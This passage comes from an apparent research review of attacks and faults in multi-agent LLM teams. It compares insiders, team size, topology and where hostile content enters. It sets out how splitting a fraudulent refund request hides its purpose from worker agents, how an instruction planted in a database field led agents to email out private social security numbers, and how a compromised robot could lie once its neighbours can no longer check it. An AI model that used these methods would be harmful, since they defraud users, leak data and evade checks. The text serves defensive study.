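An insider's messages can matter more than its share of the votes. In a team of three where everyone reads everything, an insider's message reaches two honest agents. In a team of six, it reaches five. If each honest agent has a 20 per cent chance of adopting the insider's idea, the chance that at least one does so is 36 per cent in the smaller team and 67 per cent in the larger one. The others then receive the idea from two agents instead of one. This is the entry-point model applied within the team, and the effect could outweigh the halving of the insider's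 share of the votes.

In the voting model, whether larger teams are easier to attack depends heavily on what the tester holds fixed. The next table again assumes that honest agents are right 70 per cent of the time and insiders are always wrong.

| Team size | One insider | 20% insiders | 40% insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 65% | 34% |
| 15 | 91% | 72% | 20% |
| 25 | 97% | 77% | 13% |

Growth makes a team with one insider almost immune. If insiders make up 20 per cent of the team, growth helps a little, but at 40 per cent it makes the team more likely to reach the wrong answer. Growth starts to hurt when correct votes are expected to make up less than half of the total. Honest agents here are right 70 per cent of the time, so they have to make up at least five sevenths of the team for growth not to hurt, which limits insiders to two sevenths, or about 29 per cent.

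The results from Wang and colleagues are consistent with this pattern. When attackers made up a constant 20 per cent of the group, the attack success rate fell slightly as groups grew, and it rose when they added attackers without changing the group size. The match is loose because most of the managers they tested combined answers by a method other than voting.

Their guarantee for SecMAS shows the same dependence. For a group of *m* agents with at most *f* attackers, it puts a lower limit on how similar the chosen answer will be to the correct one:

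similarity > 1 − *C*²ε, where *C* = 1 + 2√((*m* − *f* − 2) ÷ (*m* − 2*f* − 1))

Similarity is 1 for a perfect match, and ε is a small margin for the spread of the honest answers, so a smaller *C*² means a stronger guarantee. If the number of attackers stays at two, the guarantee strengthens as the group grows, with *C*² falling from 14.7 in a group of 6 to 10.2 in a group of 10 and 9.4 in a group of 20. If the attackers' share stays at 20 per cent, the same rule's guarantee weakens, with *C*² rising from 9.0 in a group of 5 to 10.2 in a group of 10 and 10.6 in a group of 20. The guarantee holds only with a certain probability, and the formula for that probability gets less favourable as *m* grows in both cases. These results are consistent with the slight fall in measured attacks, because the formula describes the worst case under its assumptions, while the experiment measured what one attack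 achieved.

A growing number of attackers is a particular problem for defences that inspect each message. He et al. propose a trust management system of this kind, which scores each message with their attention-based classifier, A-Trust, and blocks the message if its score for any type of untrustworthiness is too high. Suppose such a filter misses 10 per cent of hostile messages, and each attacker sends one message per round. With one attacker, the chance that a hostile message gets through in a given round is 10 per cent at any team size. If attackers always make up 20 per cent of the team, the chance is 10 per cent in a team of five, 19 per cent in a team of ten and 34 per cent in a team of twenty. If one hostile message is enough to do the damage, enlarging the team while keeping the share of attackers constant helps the attacker, even though it helped the defender in the vote.

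The two designs are hard to separate in very small teams. Going from one compromised agent to three in a team of four raises the hostile share from 25 to 75 per cent and turns an honest majority into a hostile one. Such a test shows what happens as attackers take over, but it gives little evidence about whether a team of twelve with three attackers would be safer than a team of four with one.

How the attacker gets in determines whether a realistic test should fix the number of hostile agents or their share of the team. Someone who breaks into one machine controls a fixed number of agents, however many others the team has. If a company fills its team from a marketplace in which a tenth of the agents are hostile, a larger team will contain more hostile agents. A tester who doesn't know which case applies can run both, with a neutral control at each team size.

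### From small tests to large teams

Most published tests use between 2 and 20 agents. Yu and colleagues based their team sizes on the mainstream frameworks of the time, which used three to ten agents. Some tests are larger, including those in SAIGuard with 80-agent teams. The largest systems that Wang and colleagues tested also had 80 agents, plus a manager, but the agents were split into four separate groups, and the attackers were always in a single group of 20.

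Tests on small teams can easily miss weaknesses that would matter in much larger ones. Suppose each agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of obeying a hostile instruction, and one obedient agent is enough for the attack to succeed. A team of five would fail in about 0.5 per cent of runs, and a tester who ran it 100 times would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing no failures. A team of 1,000 would fail in 63 per cent of runs if its agents made mistakes independently. If all 1,000 agents shared one model, read the same text and reacted in the same way, the rate would stay at 0.1 per cent, but every failure would involve the whole team. Before extrapolating from five agents to 1,000, a tester would need to know how often agents fail together. Measuring this takes runs at several team sizes and a record of each agent's behaviour as well as the team's result.

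## How does the division of work change the result?

How a team divides a task can raise or lower its attack success rate, even if the team stays the same size. Splitting the task can hide a harmful purpose from the agents that carry it out. If the results then travel along a single route, the outcome may depend on one message. But when two agents do the same work separately, the team can notice a mistake more easily.

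### Splitting a task hides its purpose

Suppose the refund shop adds an accounts agent, which can change customers' details. A customer writes: "Find my neighbour's order, change the email address on it to mine, and refund the money to my card." An agent that read the whole message would probably refuse. But the intake agent splits it into three instructions, telling the records agent to find an order, the accounts agent to update an email address, and the payment agent to send £40 to a card. Each instruction is routine, and none of the three agents can see that the order belongs to one person and the card to another.

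Suppose an agent that sees the full request refuses 90 per cent of the time, while each worker refuses its own part 10 per cent of the time. If the intake agent passes everything on and one refusal is enough to stop the fraud, the three workers stop 27 per cent of attempts (1 − 0.9³). Dividing the work therefore raises the attack success rate from 10 to 73 per cent without making any agent less likely to refuse a given request.

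Hagag and colleagues attribute much of their specialist teams' vulnerability to how the work was divided. The orchestrator split the task without judging whether it was harmful, and the specialists saw only their own instructions. In their browser tests, giving the whole plan to one executor did not increase harm, which suggests that splitting the task matters more there than delegating it. On coding tasks, however, even simple delegation increased harm. Sending every worker the original request would let them see the whole task, but it would also expose them all to any hostile text it contained.

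### A single handoff makes one message decisive

Suppose the refund team works as a chain, and the records agent finds that the customer has already had a refund. The payment agent can learn this only from the policy agent's message. If that message leaves it out, the shop pays twice, even though the records agent made no mistake.

The records agent could reduce this risk by also sending the order record straight to the payment agent. If each of the two routes independently has a 10 per cent chance of losing the fact, both lose it in 1 per cent of cases.

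How much the second route helps depends on what went wrong. If the policy agent's message never arrives, the payment agent can use the order record. If the message arrives but wrongly says that the customer has had no refund, the payment agent has two conflicting accounts and must decide which to believe. If the records agent looked up the wrong order, both routes carry the same mistake.

### Repeating the work lets a team catch errors

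Another agent can catch a mistake in the search itself only by repeating the search, and the same applies to judgements. Suppose two policy agents assess each claim separately, each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right in 81 per cent of cases, disagree in 18 per cent and are both wrong in 1 per cent. If the intake agent compares their decisions and always settles disagreements correctly, the error rate falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

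The benefit depends entirely on how well the intake agent settles disagreements. If it picked one of the two decisions at random, it would be wrong in half of the disputed cases, and the total error rate would return to 10 per cent. As Yang and colleagues point out, agreement is also weaker evidence that a decision is correct when the agents share a model or a source, because their mistakes are then less likely to be independent.

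### Faulty agents: hierarchical teams lose least

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six existing designs for agent teams by making one agent in each faulty and measuring how far performance fell. The tasks were programming, arithmetic questions with hidden traps, translation, and judging which of two texts is better. The study used two methods to introduce errors. AutoTransform rewrote an agent's instructions so that it made errors the other agents were unlikely to notice. AutoInject left the agent unchanged and put errors into its messages, by default in a fifth of the lines or sentences of every message.

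They sorted the teams into three structures. Agents in a linear team communicate in one direction, agents in a flat team all communicate both ways, and a hierarchical team mixes the two. On a scale from 0 to 100, hierarchical teams lost 5.5 points on average, flat teams 10.5 and linear teams 23.7. These averages cover both methods and two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. The ranking was the same in all four combinations of model and method. (The paper's conclusion gives losses of 12.1 and 9.2 per cent for hierarchical teams. Those match the relative losses for GPT-3.5 alone.)

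Huang and colleagues credit the hierarchical result to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of an answer because several agents worked on the same part. Their programming results support this explanation better than they support a general advantage for hierarchy. The table gives accuracy for GPT-3.5 teams with AutoInject.

| Team | Structure | Agents | Source of the errors | Accuracy without errors | Accuracy with errors | Loss in points |
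|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 5 | Code engineer | 50.0% | 26.8% | 23.2 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 3 | Coder | 76.2% | 40.9% | 35.3 |
| Camel | Flat | 2 | Assistant | 62.2% | 29.3% | 32.9 |
| SPP | Flat | 2 to 5 | Programmer | 65.2% | 34.8% | 30.4 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 3 | One debater | 62.2% | 53.7% | 8.5 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 4 | Solver | 72.6% | 49.4% | 23.2 |

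Only MAD, in which two debaters argue over the same problem and a judge gives the final answer, stands out. Its judge always has an alternative to the faulty debater's code. AgentVerse is also hierarchical, but it lost the same number of points as the linear MetaGPT, from a higher starting score. The six teams also differ in size, in their roles and in which agent delivers the result, so the average for each structure reflects these differences too.

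Huang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of structure in a smaller test, which compared a star and a complete graph with four agents each. On the arithmetic questions, AutoTransform lowered the star's score by 6 points and the complete graph's by 8, while AutoInject lowered them by 8 and 12. The researchers interpreted this as confirmation that a single leader limits the spread of errors. But the set has only 50 questions, so the gaps of 2 and 4 points amount to one and two questions.

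Adding a check can protect even a linear team. Self-collaboration runs its code through a compiler, which reliably detects syntax errors. When Huang and colleagues injected syntax errors, the team lost 0.6 points, compared with 35.3 for errors of meaning. The researchers also told every agent to challenge its colleagues' work and added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. Together, these two measures raised the team's accuracy under AutoTransform from 43.3 to 75.0 per cent, close to the 76.2 per cent it reached with no faulty agent.

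### Damaged messages: the flat team wins

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, damaged messages between agents and found a very different ranking. Their study covers more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including online shopping, software repair and office work. With damaged messages, flat teams succeeded in 53.0 per cent of runs, compared with 3.3 per cent for sequential teams and 3.2 per cent for hierarchical ones.

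In the sequential team, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision. The flat team has the same chain plus a direct link from the worker to the decision agent. In the hierarchical team, a supervisor gives the task to one worker, receives the evidence and decides.

Nearly all of the flat team's advantage arose at the final evidence handoff, when the worker passes on what it has found. When that message was lost, the flat team's success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than either other team's. When its content was altered, the advantage was 41 to 42 points. This fits the refund example, where a second route helps more against a missing message than against a false one. When the fault occurred earlier, in the request to the worker or in the results returned by its tools, the designs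 differed by less than 0.7 points, because the flat team's two routes had not yet separated.

The headline figures therefore depend heavily on where Zhou and colleagues placed the faults. In five of their six main fault conditions, the fault occurred at the final handoff. Based on their figures for missing messages, the flat team's average advantage would be about 22 points if the losses were spread equally over the three stages.

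A team can also recover without a second route if it gets another chance to collect the information. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs of website administration tasks by sequential and hierarchical teams using DeepSeek V4 Flash. When a tool result went missing, the worker later got the data again in 82 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs in which it didn't get the data again failed. When the final handoff went missing instead, the worker had already finished using its tools, and all 110 runs failed.

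When a fault was introduced into tasks that sequential and hierarchical teams completed without one, the teams failed about 97 per cent of the time, so task difficulty alone does not explain their very low success rates. However, the success check was strict, and for some tasks it could require the expected evidence to reach the end of the workflow as well as a correct answer. One run on a discussion site produced the right answer but counted as a failure because the message lacked three required pieces of evidence. Checking only the answers would presumably have given higher success rates.

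### Why the two rankings differ

The two studies use "flat" and "hierarchical" for different designs. Every link in Zhou and colleagues' flat team runs one way, so Huang and colleagues would not call it flat. Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical team, with one supervisor and one worker, closely resembles Camel, in which a "User" agent instructs an "Assistant" and refines its output. Huang and colleagues classify Camel as flat. Unlike the judge in MAD, the supervisor in Zhou and colleagues' team never sees competing answers, because it has only one worker.

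Even within Huang and colleagues' paper, the meaning of "hierarchy" is not entirely clear. They formally define it as a tree without loops, but in their example two agents write to each other, which is a loop.

The difference in results depends more on whether an undamaged version of the message reaches the final decision-maker than on whether a study altered agents or messages. AutoInject alters messages, yet it gave the same ranking as AutoTransform, which alters agents. By default, AutoInject puts errors into everything the chosen agent sends. Zhou and colleagues' faults usually hit only one of the flat team's two routes, while the direct link carried the evidence exactly as the worker wrote it.

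Both results are consistent with the idea that a team withstands a fault if the agent making the final decision has another usable source. In MAD, that source is the other debater's answer. In the newer flat team, it is a second copy of the worker's evidence. A copy protects against a lost or altered message, but it can't correct the worker's own mistake.

A small follow-up by Zhou and colleagues supports this. The flat team succeeded in all 18 runs when corruption affected only the handoff to the verifier, and failed in all 18 when it affected every path that carried evidence. A full test would put a faulty worker into the newer flat team and a second worker into the newer hierarchical team. Neither study did this, and their tasks, models and scoring differ, so the explanation is plausible but not proven.

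Labels are just as unreliable in other studies, such as for the hierarchies in MASTER, where the attack always began at the best-connected agent. Yang and colleagues warn that changing the architecture may alter the communication links, shared state, authority and oversight all at once, and they ask researchers to state which of these varied. For the comparison above, a reader would need to know at least how many agents produce the evidence, how many routes carry it and who checks it, none of which can be inferred from the word "hierarchical".

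### Accidental faults are not attacks

Zhou and colleagues measured reliability using faults that weren't chosen to achieve a harmful goal, so the flat team's 53.0 per cent task success rate doesn't mean that attacks on it would fail 53.0 per cent of the time.

Some of these findings also apply to attacks. If a team cannot finish without a particular message, an attacker who can block that message can stop the team. The results also show where such messages are, which would help a tester decide where to place an attack. An attacker who only wants to halt the work may just need to cause a fault in the right place.

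A second route protects a team much less against attacks than against accidental faults. Two routes rarely fail together by accident if their faults are independent, but an attacker may reach both, or may control the worker whose evidence they both carry. The flat team's direct link also bypasses the verifier, so a hostile worker could use it to send false evidence straight to the decision agent. This link makes the team more reliable but might also make it easier to attack, which Zhou and colleagues did not test.

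Attackers can also choose the faults that are hardest to notice. A lost final handoff always produced an immediate sign of failure in the runs with complete detection records, but 76.2 per cent of failures caused by incomplete messages produced no such sign. In matched runs, the flat design had far fewer failures than the sequential one (32.1 per cent against 94.6 per cent), but almost as many silent failures, meaning those with no immediate sign (16.6 per cent against 17.6 per cent). The flat design's advantage would probably shrink against an attacker who made only changes that cause silent failures.

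The same behavior may count as a failure in one test and a success in another. A sequential refund team that stops whenever evidence is missing, such as a message, would do very badly in a reliability test because it fails honest customers. It might do rather well in a test of payment fraud, since stopping prevents the forbidden payment the attacker wanted.

Huang and colleagues' faulty agents are closer to insiders, since AutoTransform tells them to make errors that others won't notice, but they aren't promoting a particular wrong answer. Those running on GPT-3.5 tended to lose track of their hidden instructions when other agents asked for corrections, whereas a determined insider would defend its errors. The 5.5-point loss for hierarchical teams may therefore understate the damage such an insider could do. Neither study tests whether splitting a task hides a harmful purpose, because all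 their tasks are legitimate.

### Weak planners and weak executors

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests teams of one planner and one executor on ordinary tasks and under deliberate attack. The planner reads the request and writes a plan, and the executor carries it out with tools. The benchmark has 84 ordinary tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel, and email and calendar management. It varies the model behind each agent, which agents have memory, where hostile text enters, and whether the attacker aims to cause a harmful action, leak private data or exhaust computing resources.

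On benign tasks, a weak planner lowered performance more than a weak executor did. The table shows benign performance when both agents use the stronger of two models and when one of them uses the weaker.

| Models, stronger and weaker | Both stronger | Weaker executor | Weaker planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | 70.2% | 71.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.4% | 40.8% | 33.8% |

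With the GPT models, using a weaker model as the executor did not lower performance, but using one as the planner lowered it by more than 21 points. With the Gemini models, both substitutions lowered performance substantially, so the executor's quality can matter a great deal too. Two DeepSeek models showed hardly any difference in either role, perhaps because they were similarly good at these tasks.

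The planner probably matters so much because there is only one handoff. In PEAR, the executor is instructed to follow the plan's steps exactly and in order, so even a capable executor has little freedom to repair a bad plan. When GPT-5-nano was the planner, replacing a GPT-5-nano executor with the stronger GPT-5-mini lowered performance from 57.7 to 48.7 per cent.

Memory also mattered most for the planner. With GPT-5 planning and GPT-5-mini executing, performance rose from 69.5 to 86.6 per cent when only the planner could recall earlier steps. Giving the executor memory too added nothing. Dong and colleagues conclude that executor memory has little effect. This fits most of their teams, but executor memory added about 10 points for the two teams with Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner.

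These results don't show that a weak planner makes a team easier to attack, because none of the attack tests used GPT-5-nano or Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner. The tests covered three pairings from each of the GPT and Gemini families, and harmful requests succeeded in 81 to 93 per cent of attempts, depending on the pairing. Dong and colleagues report that teams that did better on ordinary tasks were also easier to attack, probably because they follow instructions better. That is plausible, but three pairings per family are too few to establish a trend, and the GPT teams differed by only about 3 points on ordinary tasks and 4 on harmful ones.

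These high rates don't show that dividing the work caused the failures either, because Dong and colleagues compare the teams only with one another, not with a single agent. Any agent would also find it hard to recognise some of the requests as attacks. In one, the user claims to fear that someone has broken into their account and asks for a new password and a name change. A genuine customer could write much the same message, so stopping this attack probably requires an identity check.

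Running the same attacks with weaker planners would fill part of the gap, but only if the tester recorded why each attack failed. A weak planner might recognise a harmful request and refuse it, or it might accept the request but write a plan that doesn't work. Either would lower the attack success rate, but in the second case a better planner would make the team more dangerous.

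## How much depends on the attacker's position?

The attacker's position can decide whether an attack does any damage. In one experiment, an insider at the centre of a star-shaped network cut the team's rate of agreement from 24 to 2 per cent, but the same insider did no harm at the edge. "Position" covers at least four things: how many agents the attacker can write to, whether the others can communicate only through it, how late it acts, and what tools or authority it can use. Most published comparisons change several of these at once.

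The refund shop shows how they can differ. Suppose its four agents form a star with the intake agent at the centre, and one of the four is hostile.

| Hostile agent | Writes directly to | Do others need it to communicate? | When it acts | How it can cause a payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 3 agents | Yes | First, and between all later steps | By ordering the payment agent to pay |
| Policy | 1 agent | No | In the middle | By misleading the intake agent |
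| Payment | 1 agent | No | Last | Directly |

The most dangerous position depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants money does best as the payment agent, even though that agent can influence only one other agent. An attacker who wants to stop all refunds would do better as the intake agent.

### One insider on six graphs

Ju and colleagues tested the effect of the attacker's position most directly, by moving one insider around six graphs. They used a six-agent version of their consensus game, in which agents must gather at one position on a line. In each round, an agent sees only its direct neighbours' positions and latest messages, then writes a short message and chooses its next position. The team succeeds if all five honest agents are at the same position within 20 rounds.

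The honest agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, each with instructions to be stubborn, suggestible or neutral. The control runs used a neutral agent and the same starting positions and personalities. Ju and colleagues ran 200 games for each of four random seeds, or 800 games per condition.

| Graph and insider's place | Honest agents it writes to | Agreement without insider | Agreement with insider | Change in points | Share of agreements lost |
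|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, centre | 5 | 24.1% | 1.8% | −22.4 | 93% |
| Complete graph | 5 | 38.4% | 17.7% | −20.6 | 54% |
| Chain, middle | 2 | 12.9% | 2.5% | −10.4 | 81% |
| Ring | 2 | 10.9% | 1.7% | −9.1 | 84% |
| Chain, end | 1 | 2.6% | 4.2% | +1.6 | None |
| Star, leaf | 1 | 80.4% | 88.1% | +7.7 | None |

Ju and colleagues conclude that the insider's position matters more than the number of links in the graph, and that the insider needs direct contact with the agents it is trying to influence. This fits their results well. The team lost about 20 points when the insider could write to all five honest agents, about 10 when it could write to two, and none when it could write to one.

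### Points and proportions give different rankings

The insider prevented about 84 per cent of the agreements that would otherwise have happened on the ring, and about 54 per cent on the complete graph. The agreement rate fell by fewer points on the ring (9, compared with 21 on the complete graph) because the ring's agents agreed in only 10.9 per cent of games even without an attack.

A team making 800 decisions would lose more of them on the complete graph (about 165, compared with 73 on the ring). But the proportion is a better measure of how easily a team can still succeed with an insider present, and by that measure the ring looks far weaker.

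Comparing proportional changes is also a problem, because the ranking depends on whether one counts successes or failures. Failures rose by a third on the complete graph, from 61.6 to 82.3 per cent, but only by a tenth on the ring, from 89.1 to 98.3 per cent. The odds of agreement (successes divided by failures) give the same comparison either way. The insider cut these odds by a factor of about 3 on the complete graph, 6 in the middle of the chain, 7 on the ring and 17 at the centre of the star.

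On this measure, the complete graph was the least damaged of the four, even though the insider could write to everyone. The claim that more reach means more damage therefore holds when damage is measured in points, but not when it is measured in odds. An insider does the most damage at the centre of the star on every measure except the rise in failures, which is slightly larger in the complete graph.

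The two cases in which the insider had a single link are weak evidence that such an insider is harmless. Agents in the chain hardly ever agreed even without an attack, so an insider at its end had almost no agreement to disrupt. In the star, the insider sat at a leaf, and its only neighbour was a stubborn agent.

### What else changes with the graph

That stubborn agent affected agreement more than the insider did. Without an attack, the star reached agreement in 80.4 per cent of games with a stubborn agent at the centre and in 24.1 per cent with a neutral one. This 56-point gap is more than twice the largest effect of any insider. It presumably arises because the other agents can easily converge on one that barely moves.

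Ju and colleagues conclude that one well-connected agent that doesn't change its mind is enough to neutralise the insider. This is true in their game, where any shared position counts as success. Relying on such an agent would be risky in the refund shop, where a stubborn intake agent could misjudge a claim and persuade everyone else. The insider might also have done much more damage from the leaf if the central agent had been suggestible, but Ju and colleagues didn't test this.

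The experiment gives mixed evidence on whether an insider benefits when other agents can communicate only through it. Removing an insider from the centre of the star or the middle of the chain would cut honest agents off from one another, but removing one from the complete graph or the ring would not. Results were much worse with the insider at the star's centre than on the complete graph, both in proportion and in odds. With the insider in the middle of the chain, they were about as bad as on the ring on every measure.

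Another possible explanation is that the insider does more damage when it supplies more of what its neighbours read. On the complete graph, each honest agent hears from five others, so the insider supplies a fifth of the messages each one reads. It supplies half when it is on the ring or in the middle of the chain, and all of them when it is at the centre of the star. The share of agreements lost rises in the same order, from 54 per cent to between 81 and 84 per cent and then to 93 per cent. But this pattern is based on only four results, and the tests of team size don't support the simplest version of the explanation.

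In those tests, Ju and colleagues kept the complete graph and varied the number of honest agents from four to eight. The table gives the results after 20 rounds.

| Honest agents | Agreement without insider | Agreement with insider | Share of agreements lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56.1% | 23.0% | 59% |
| 5 | 45.3% | 19.4% | 57% |
| 6 | 44.4% | 20.6% | 54% |
| 7 | 46.8% | 19.3% | 59% |
| 8 | 48.7% | 22.9% | 53% |

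From the smallest team to the largest, the insider's reach doubled and its share of each agent's messages fell from a quarter to an eighth, but the share of agreements lost hardly changed. The two effects may have cancelled out, or neither may matter much on a complete graph. Even when the teams had more time, more than 60 per cent of the attacked games had not ended in agreement after 50 rounds, compared with 36 to 48 per cent of the games without an insider.

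All of these comparisons are less certain than one would expect from 800 games, because results varied widely between the four seeds. If the seeds are treated as the sample, the 95 per cent interval is roughly −7 to 48 points for the loss on the complete graph and 4 to 14 points for the loss on the ring. The team-size tests make it very likely that the insider does real damage on a complete graph, but how much more damage it does there than on the ring is uncertain. The insider had also learned its tactics only on a complete graph of four agents, so one prepared for the ring might do better there.

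### Which messages matter most

An insider controls everything that one agent sends. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) instead tested attacks on a single link from one agent to another. They ran each task normally, then reran it for each link in turn, replacing that link's messages with plausible but wrong information. Because the task, model, topology and attacker's goal stayed the same, this is the best-controlled available test of how much it matters where hostile content enters. An attack succeeded if it made the team fail a task that it had completed correctly without the attack.

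One of their teams closely resembles the refund shop. It has customer-facing, database, policy and transaction agents and a supervisor, and it decides 20 cases about refunds, exchanges and warranties. In one case, rewriting the database agent's message turned a correct refusal into an approval.

In this team, the most damaging fifth of the links accounted for 59 per cent of successful attacks. That figure is probably a little too high, because Li and colleagues chose the worst links from the same results they then counted, and some links will have looked bad by chance. Even so, successful attacks were far from evenly spread across the links.

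The average success rate in customer service was about 35 per cent for a chain and 10 per cent for a mesh. Chains had the lowest rate of all in MASTER, but the attack there always began at the same agent and succeeded by spreading harmful output. Li and colleagues counted wrong decisions, which other agents can prevent if they have the right information from elsewhere. The altered link in a chain of five agents is one of four and may carry a fact that nobody else has, which is less likely in a mesh of five, where it is one of 20.

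The mesh would look less secure if the attacker were one of the agents. Each agent in a five-agent mesh controls four outgoing links, compared with at most one in this chain. The 10 per cent average applies to an attacker who can alter one link, so it may understate what a hostile agent could do.

Li and colleagues also tried to predict which links were dangerous without attacking them. They first used only the topology, including how many of the shortest routes between agents used a link and whether messages could take another route. Choosing the top tenth of links by this method covered 16.9 per cent of successful attacks, barely better than the 15.5 per cent for random choice.

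Two added tests on ordinary runs measured how much the team's accuracy fell when a link was removed or its messages were replaced with empty filler. With these tests, the top tenth of ranked links covered 33.9 per cent of successful attacks, close to the 39.6 per cent for a ranking that used the attack results themselves. A diagram of who writes to whom is therefore a poor guide to the best position for an attacker. It shows that the policy agent writes to the supervisor, but not whether the supervisor needs the message to decide the case.

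Choosing links well could also make up for attacking fewer of them. Attacks on the two highest-ranked links succeeded 48 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for two random links and 50 per cent for five random links. But in the two topologies with the fewest links, five links covered the whole team, so this comparison slightly favours the random choice.

The attacker's entry point matters less when agents share information. In a debate where every agent had the full question, the average attack success rate was at most 7 per cent. An agent that has the original question can notice a false version of it, but the debate also used different tasks, so shared information may not explain the whole gap.

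### Late messages and the cost of checking

Acting late can help an attacker because fewer agents are left to catch a lie. Suppose the refund team works as a one-way chain, and each later agent independently catches a lie 30 per cent of the time. A lie from the intake agent gets past all three later agents in 34 per cent of cases (0.7³). A lie from the records agent survives in 49 per cent of cases, and one from the policy agent in 70 per cent.

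But a late attacker cannot change what earlier agents have done. A hostile policy agent in this chain can't make the records agent open another customer's file, because the records agent has already finished its work. An early attacker can influence more agents, but more agents might also stop it.

Li and colleagues have some evidence that a link's closeness to the final decision is, alone, a poor guide to how dangerous the link is in general. When they added closeness to their ranking, the top fifth of links covered 4.4 percentage points less of the successful attacks than before. Closeness may still matter for a particular team.

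Lateness matters more when each check uses up a limited resource. *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) studies a team of robots that measure the cells of a grid and combine their readings into a map. A robot can check a neighbour's report by measuring the same cell again, but this uses one of its own measurements. With four robots, 36 cells and 14 measurements per robot, each robot has about five to spare once the team has covered the grid.

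They derive a lower limit on the chance that a neighbour checks a given report. If every neighbour is in the same situation, it simplifies to

chance of a check ≥ 1 − (1 − 1/*E*)^(*ds*)

Here *d* is the number of neighbours, *s* is the number of checks each of them makes while the report is waiting, and *E* is the largest number of reports competing for those checks. The formula assumes that robots choose at random which report to check. With ten competing reports and five checks per neighbour, the chance is at least 41 per cent with one neighbour and 79 per cent with three. If the report arrives so late that each of the three neighbours has only one check left, this minimum drops to 27 per cent.

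More links can therefore work against an attacker, since every neighbour that hears a false report might also check it. In a test with six robots, Anand and Pappas varied the number of neighbours of one robot from one to four. When the robots followed a fixed script, neighbours checked 37 per cent of that robot's reports when it had one neighbour and 89 per cent when it had four. When a language model controlled the robots, they checked 84 per cent of the reports with three neighbours but only 72 per cent with four, though with just ten runs per setting, the drop could be chance.

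All the robots in that test were honest, so it measured checking but not damage. In a separate test with a compromised robot, damage was lower where checking was more common. Each map cell had a value from 0 to 100. The compromised robot added errors totalling 278 to the map of a scripted team, which checked about 37 per cent of its reports, and 99 to the map of a language-model team, which checked roughly 60 to 70 per cent. Both totals are for an attacker willing to cause two extra alarms. A more cautious attacker did less damage to both teams.

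A compromised robot can also choose when to lie. Every entry on the shared map names the robot that made it, so the attacker can work out how many measurements its neighbours have left. Once they have none, it can lie without risk of being checked. Anand and Pappas propose setting a deadline for new reports and reserving some measurements to check them afterwards. They show mathematically that this would help, but did not test it in their experiments.

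Agents in the consensus game could do none of this because they had no outside fact to check. The refund shop is an intermediate case. The payment agent could reopen the order record before every payment, but that would take time and money and require access to the database.

### Using another agent's tools

An attacker with few links to other agents can still do serious harm if it can get them to use their tools. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small office team with an orchestrator, a database agent and an email agent. The database has a public table and a private one with social security numbers. The database agent can open the private table only when the user has permission, so the attacker cannot simply ask for the numbers.

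Instead, the attacker puts an instruction into a text field in the public table. Later, an authorised employee asks an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague works in. The database agent reads the instruction while looking up the answer, fetches the private numbers and tells the orchestrator that the numbers must be sent to a certain address. The orchestrator passes this on to the email agent, which sends them. The database agent has no email tool and no information about the email agent.

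Naik and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the right data reached the right address. When the attacker did not know how the database was organised, about one query in 7 to 9 led to a leak with GPT-4.1-mini and about one in 34 to 56 with GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked the data in this set-up. These models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

The experiment also shows that a strong model gives more protection in the other two roles than as the orchestrator. With GPT-4.1-mini as the orchestrator and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4 in the other roles, four of the six test conditions produced no leaks, and the worst produced one in 84 queries. With the models swapped, there was a leak every 6 to 16 queries. The stronger orchestrator gave little protection, apparently because the weaker database agent had rephrased the hostile instruction and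 the orchestrator no longer recognised it as an attack.

This suggests that the agent that reads the hostile text matters more than the orchestrator, at least for this kind of attack. The result might be the opposite if a malicious user typed the request, because it would reach the orchestrator first. Naik and colleagues also replaced the database and email agents together, so the test doesn't completely separate their roles.

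Naik and colleagues then varied the number of agents, but some of these comparisons also changed the attacker's goal. Teams without an email agent can't send email, so the attacker tried to copy the private data into the public table instead. Claude Sonnet 4 with an orchestrator and a database agent did this about once in 78 to 500 queries. When the team gained an email agent and the goal became sending the data out, the model never complied. The researchers suggest that its training may have made it wary of suspicious email addresses, so the difference may not be due to the extra agent.

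Two of the set-ups share a goal: the database agent on its own and the same agent under an orchestrator. With GPT-4.1, adding the orchestrator raised the leak rate from about one per 167–250 queries to one per 42–63. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate stayed the same or fell slightly. An orchestrator between the user and the exposed agent can evidently make a leak more likely, but doesn't always.

### When the attack changes with the position

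Two studies compare entry points in longer pipelines, and both report large differences. In both, however, the attack changes along with the position.

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, ran four attacks on a team of ten agents with three different models.

| Attack | Where it enters | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
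| Prompt injection | Retrieved content | The text passes through at least two handoffs unnoticed | 61–72% |
| False agreement | Plans and reviewers' verdicts | The orchestrator accepts the result without checking it | 79–83% |
| Plan hijacking | The planner | The team follows less than half of its plan | 81–86% |
| Replaced agents | Up to two of three parallel agents | Later agents accept the hostile text and pass it on | 76–78% |

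The success checks differ so much that we can learn almost nothing from these rates about which position is weakest. A prompt injection that fails its own check might pass the one for replaced agents. Bappy and colleagues call prompt injection the most effective attack, although it has the lowest success rate in their results. They may be referring to the team's accuracy, which they report dropped most sharply under that attack.

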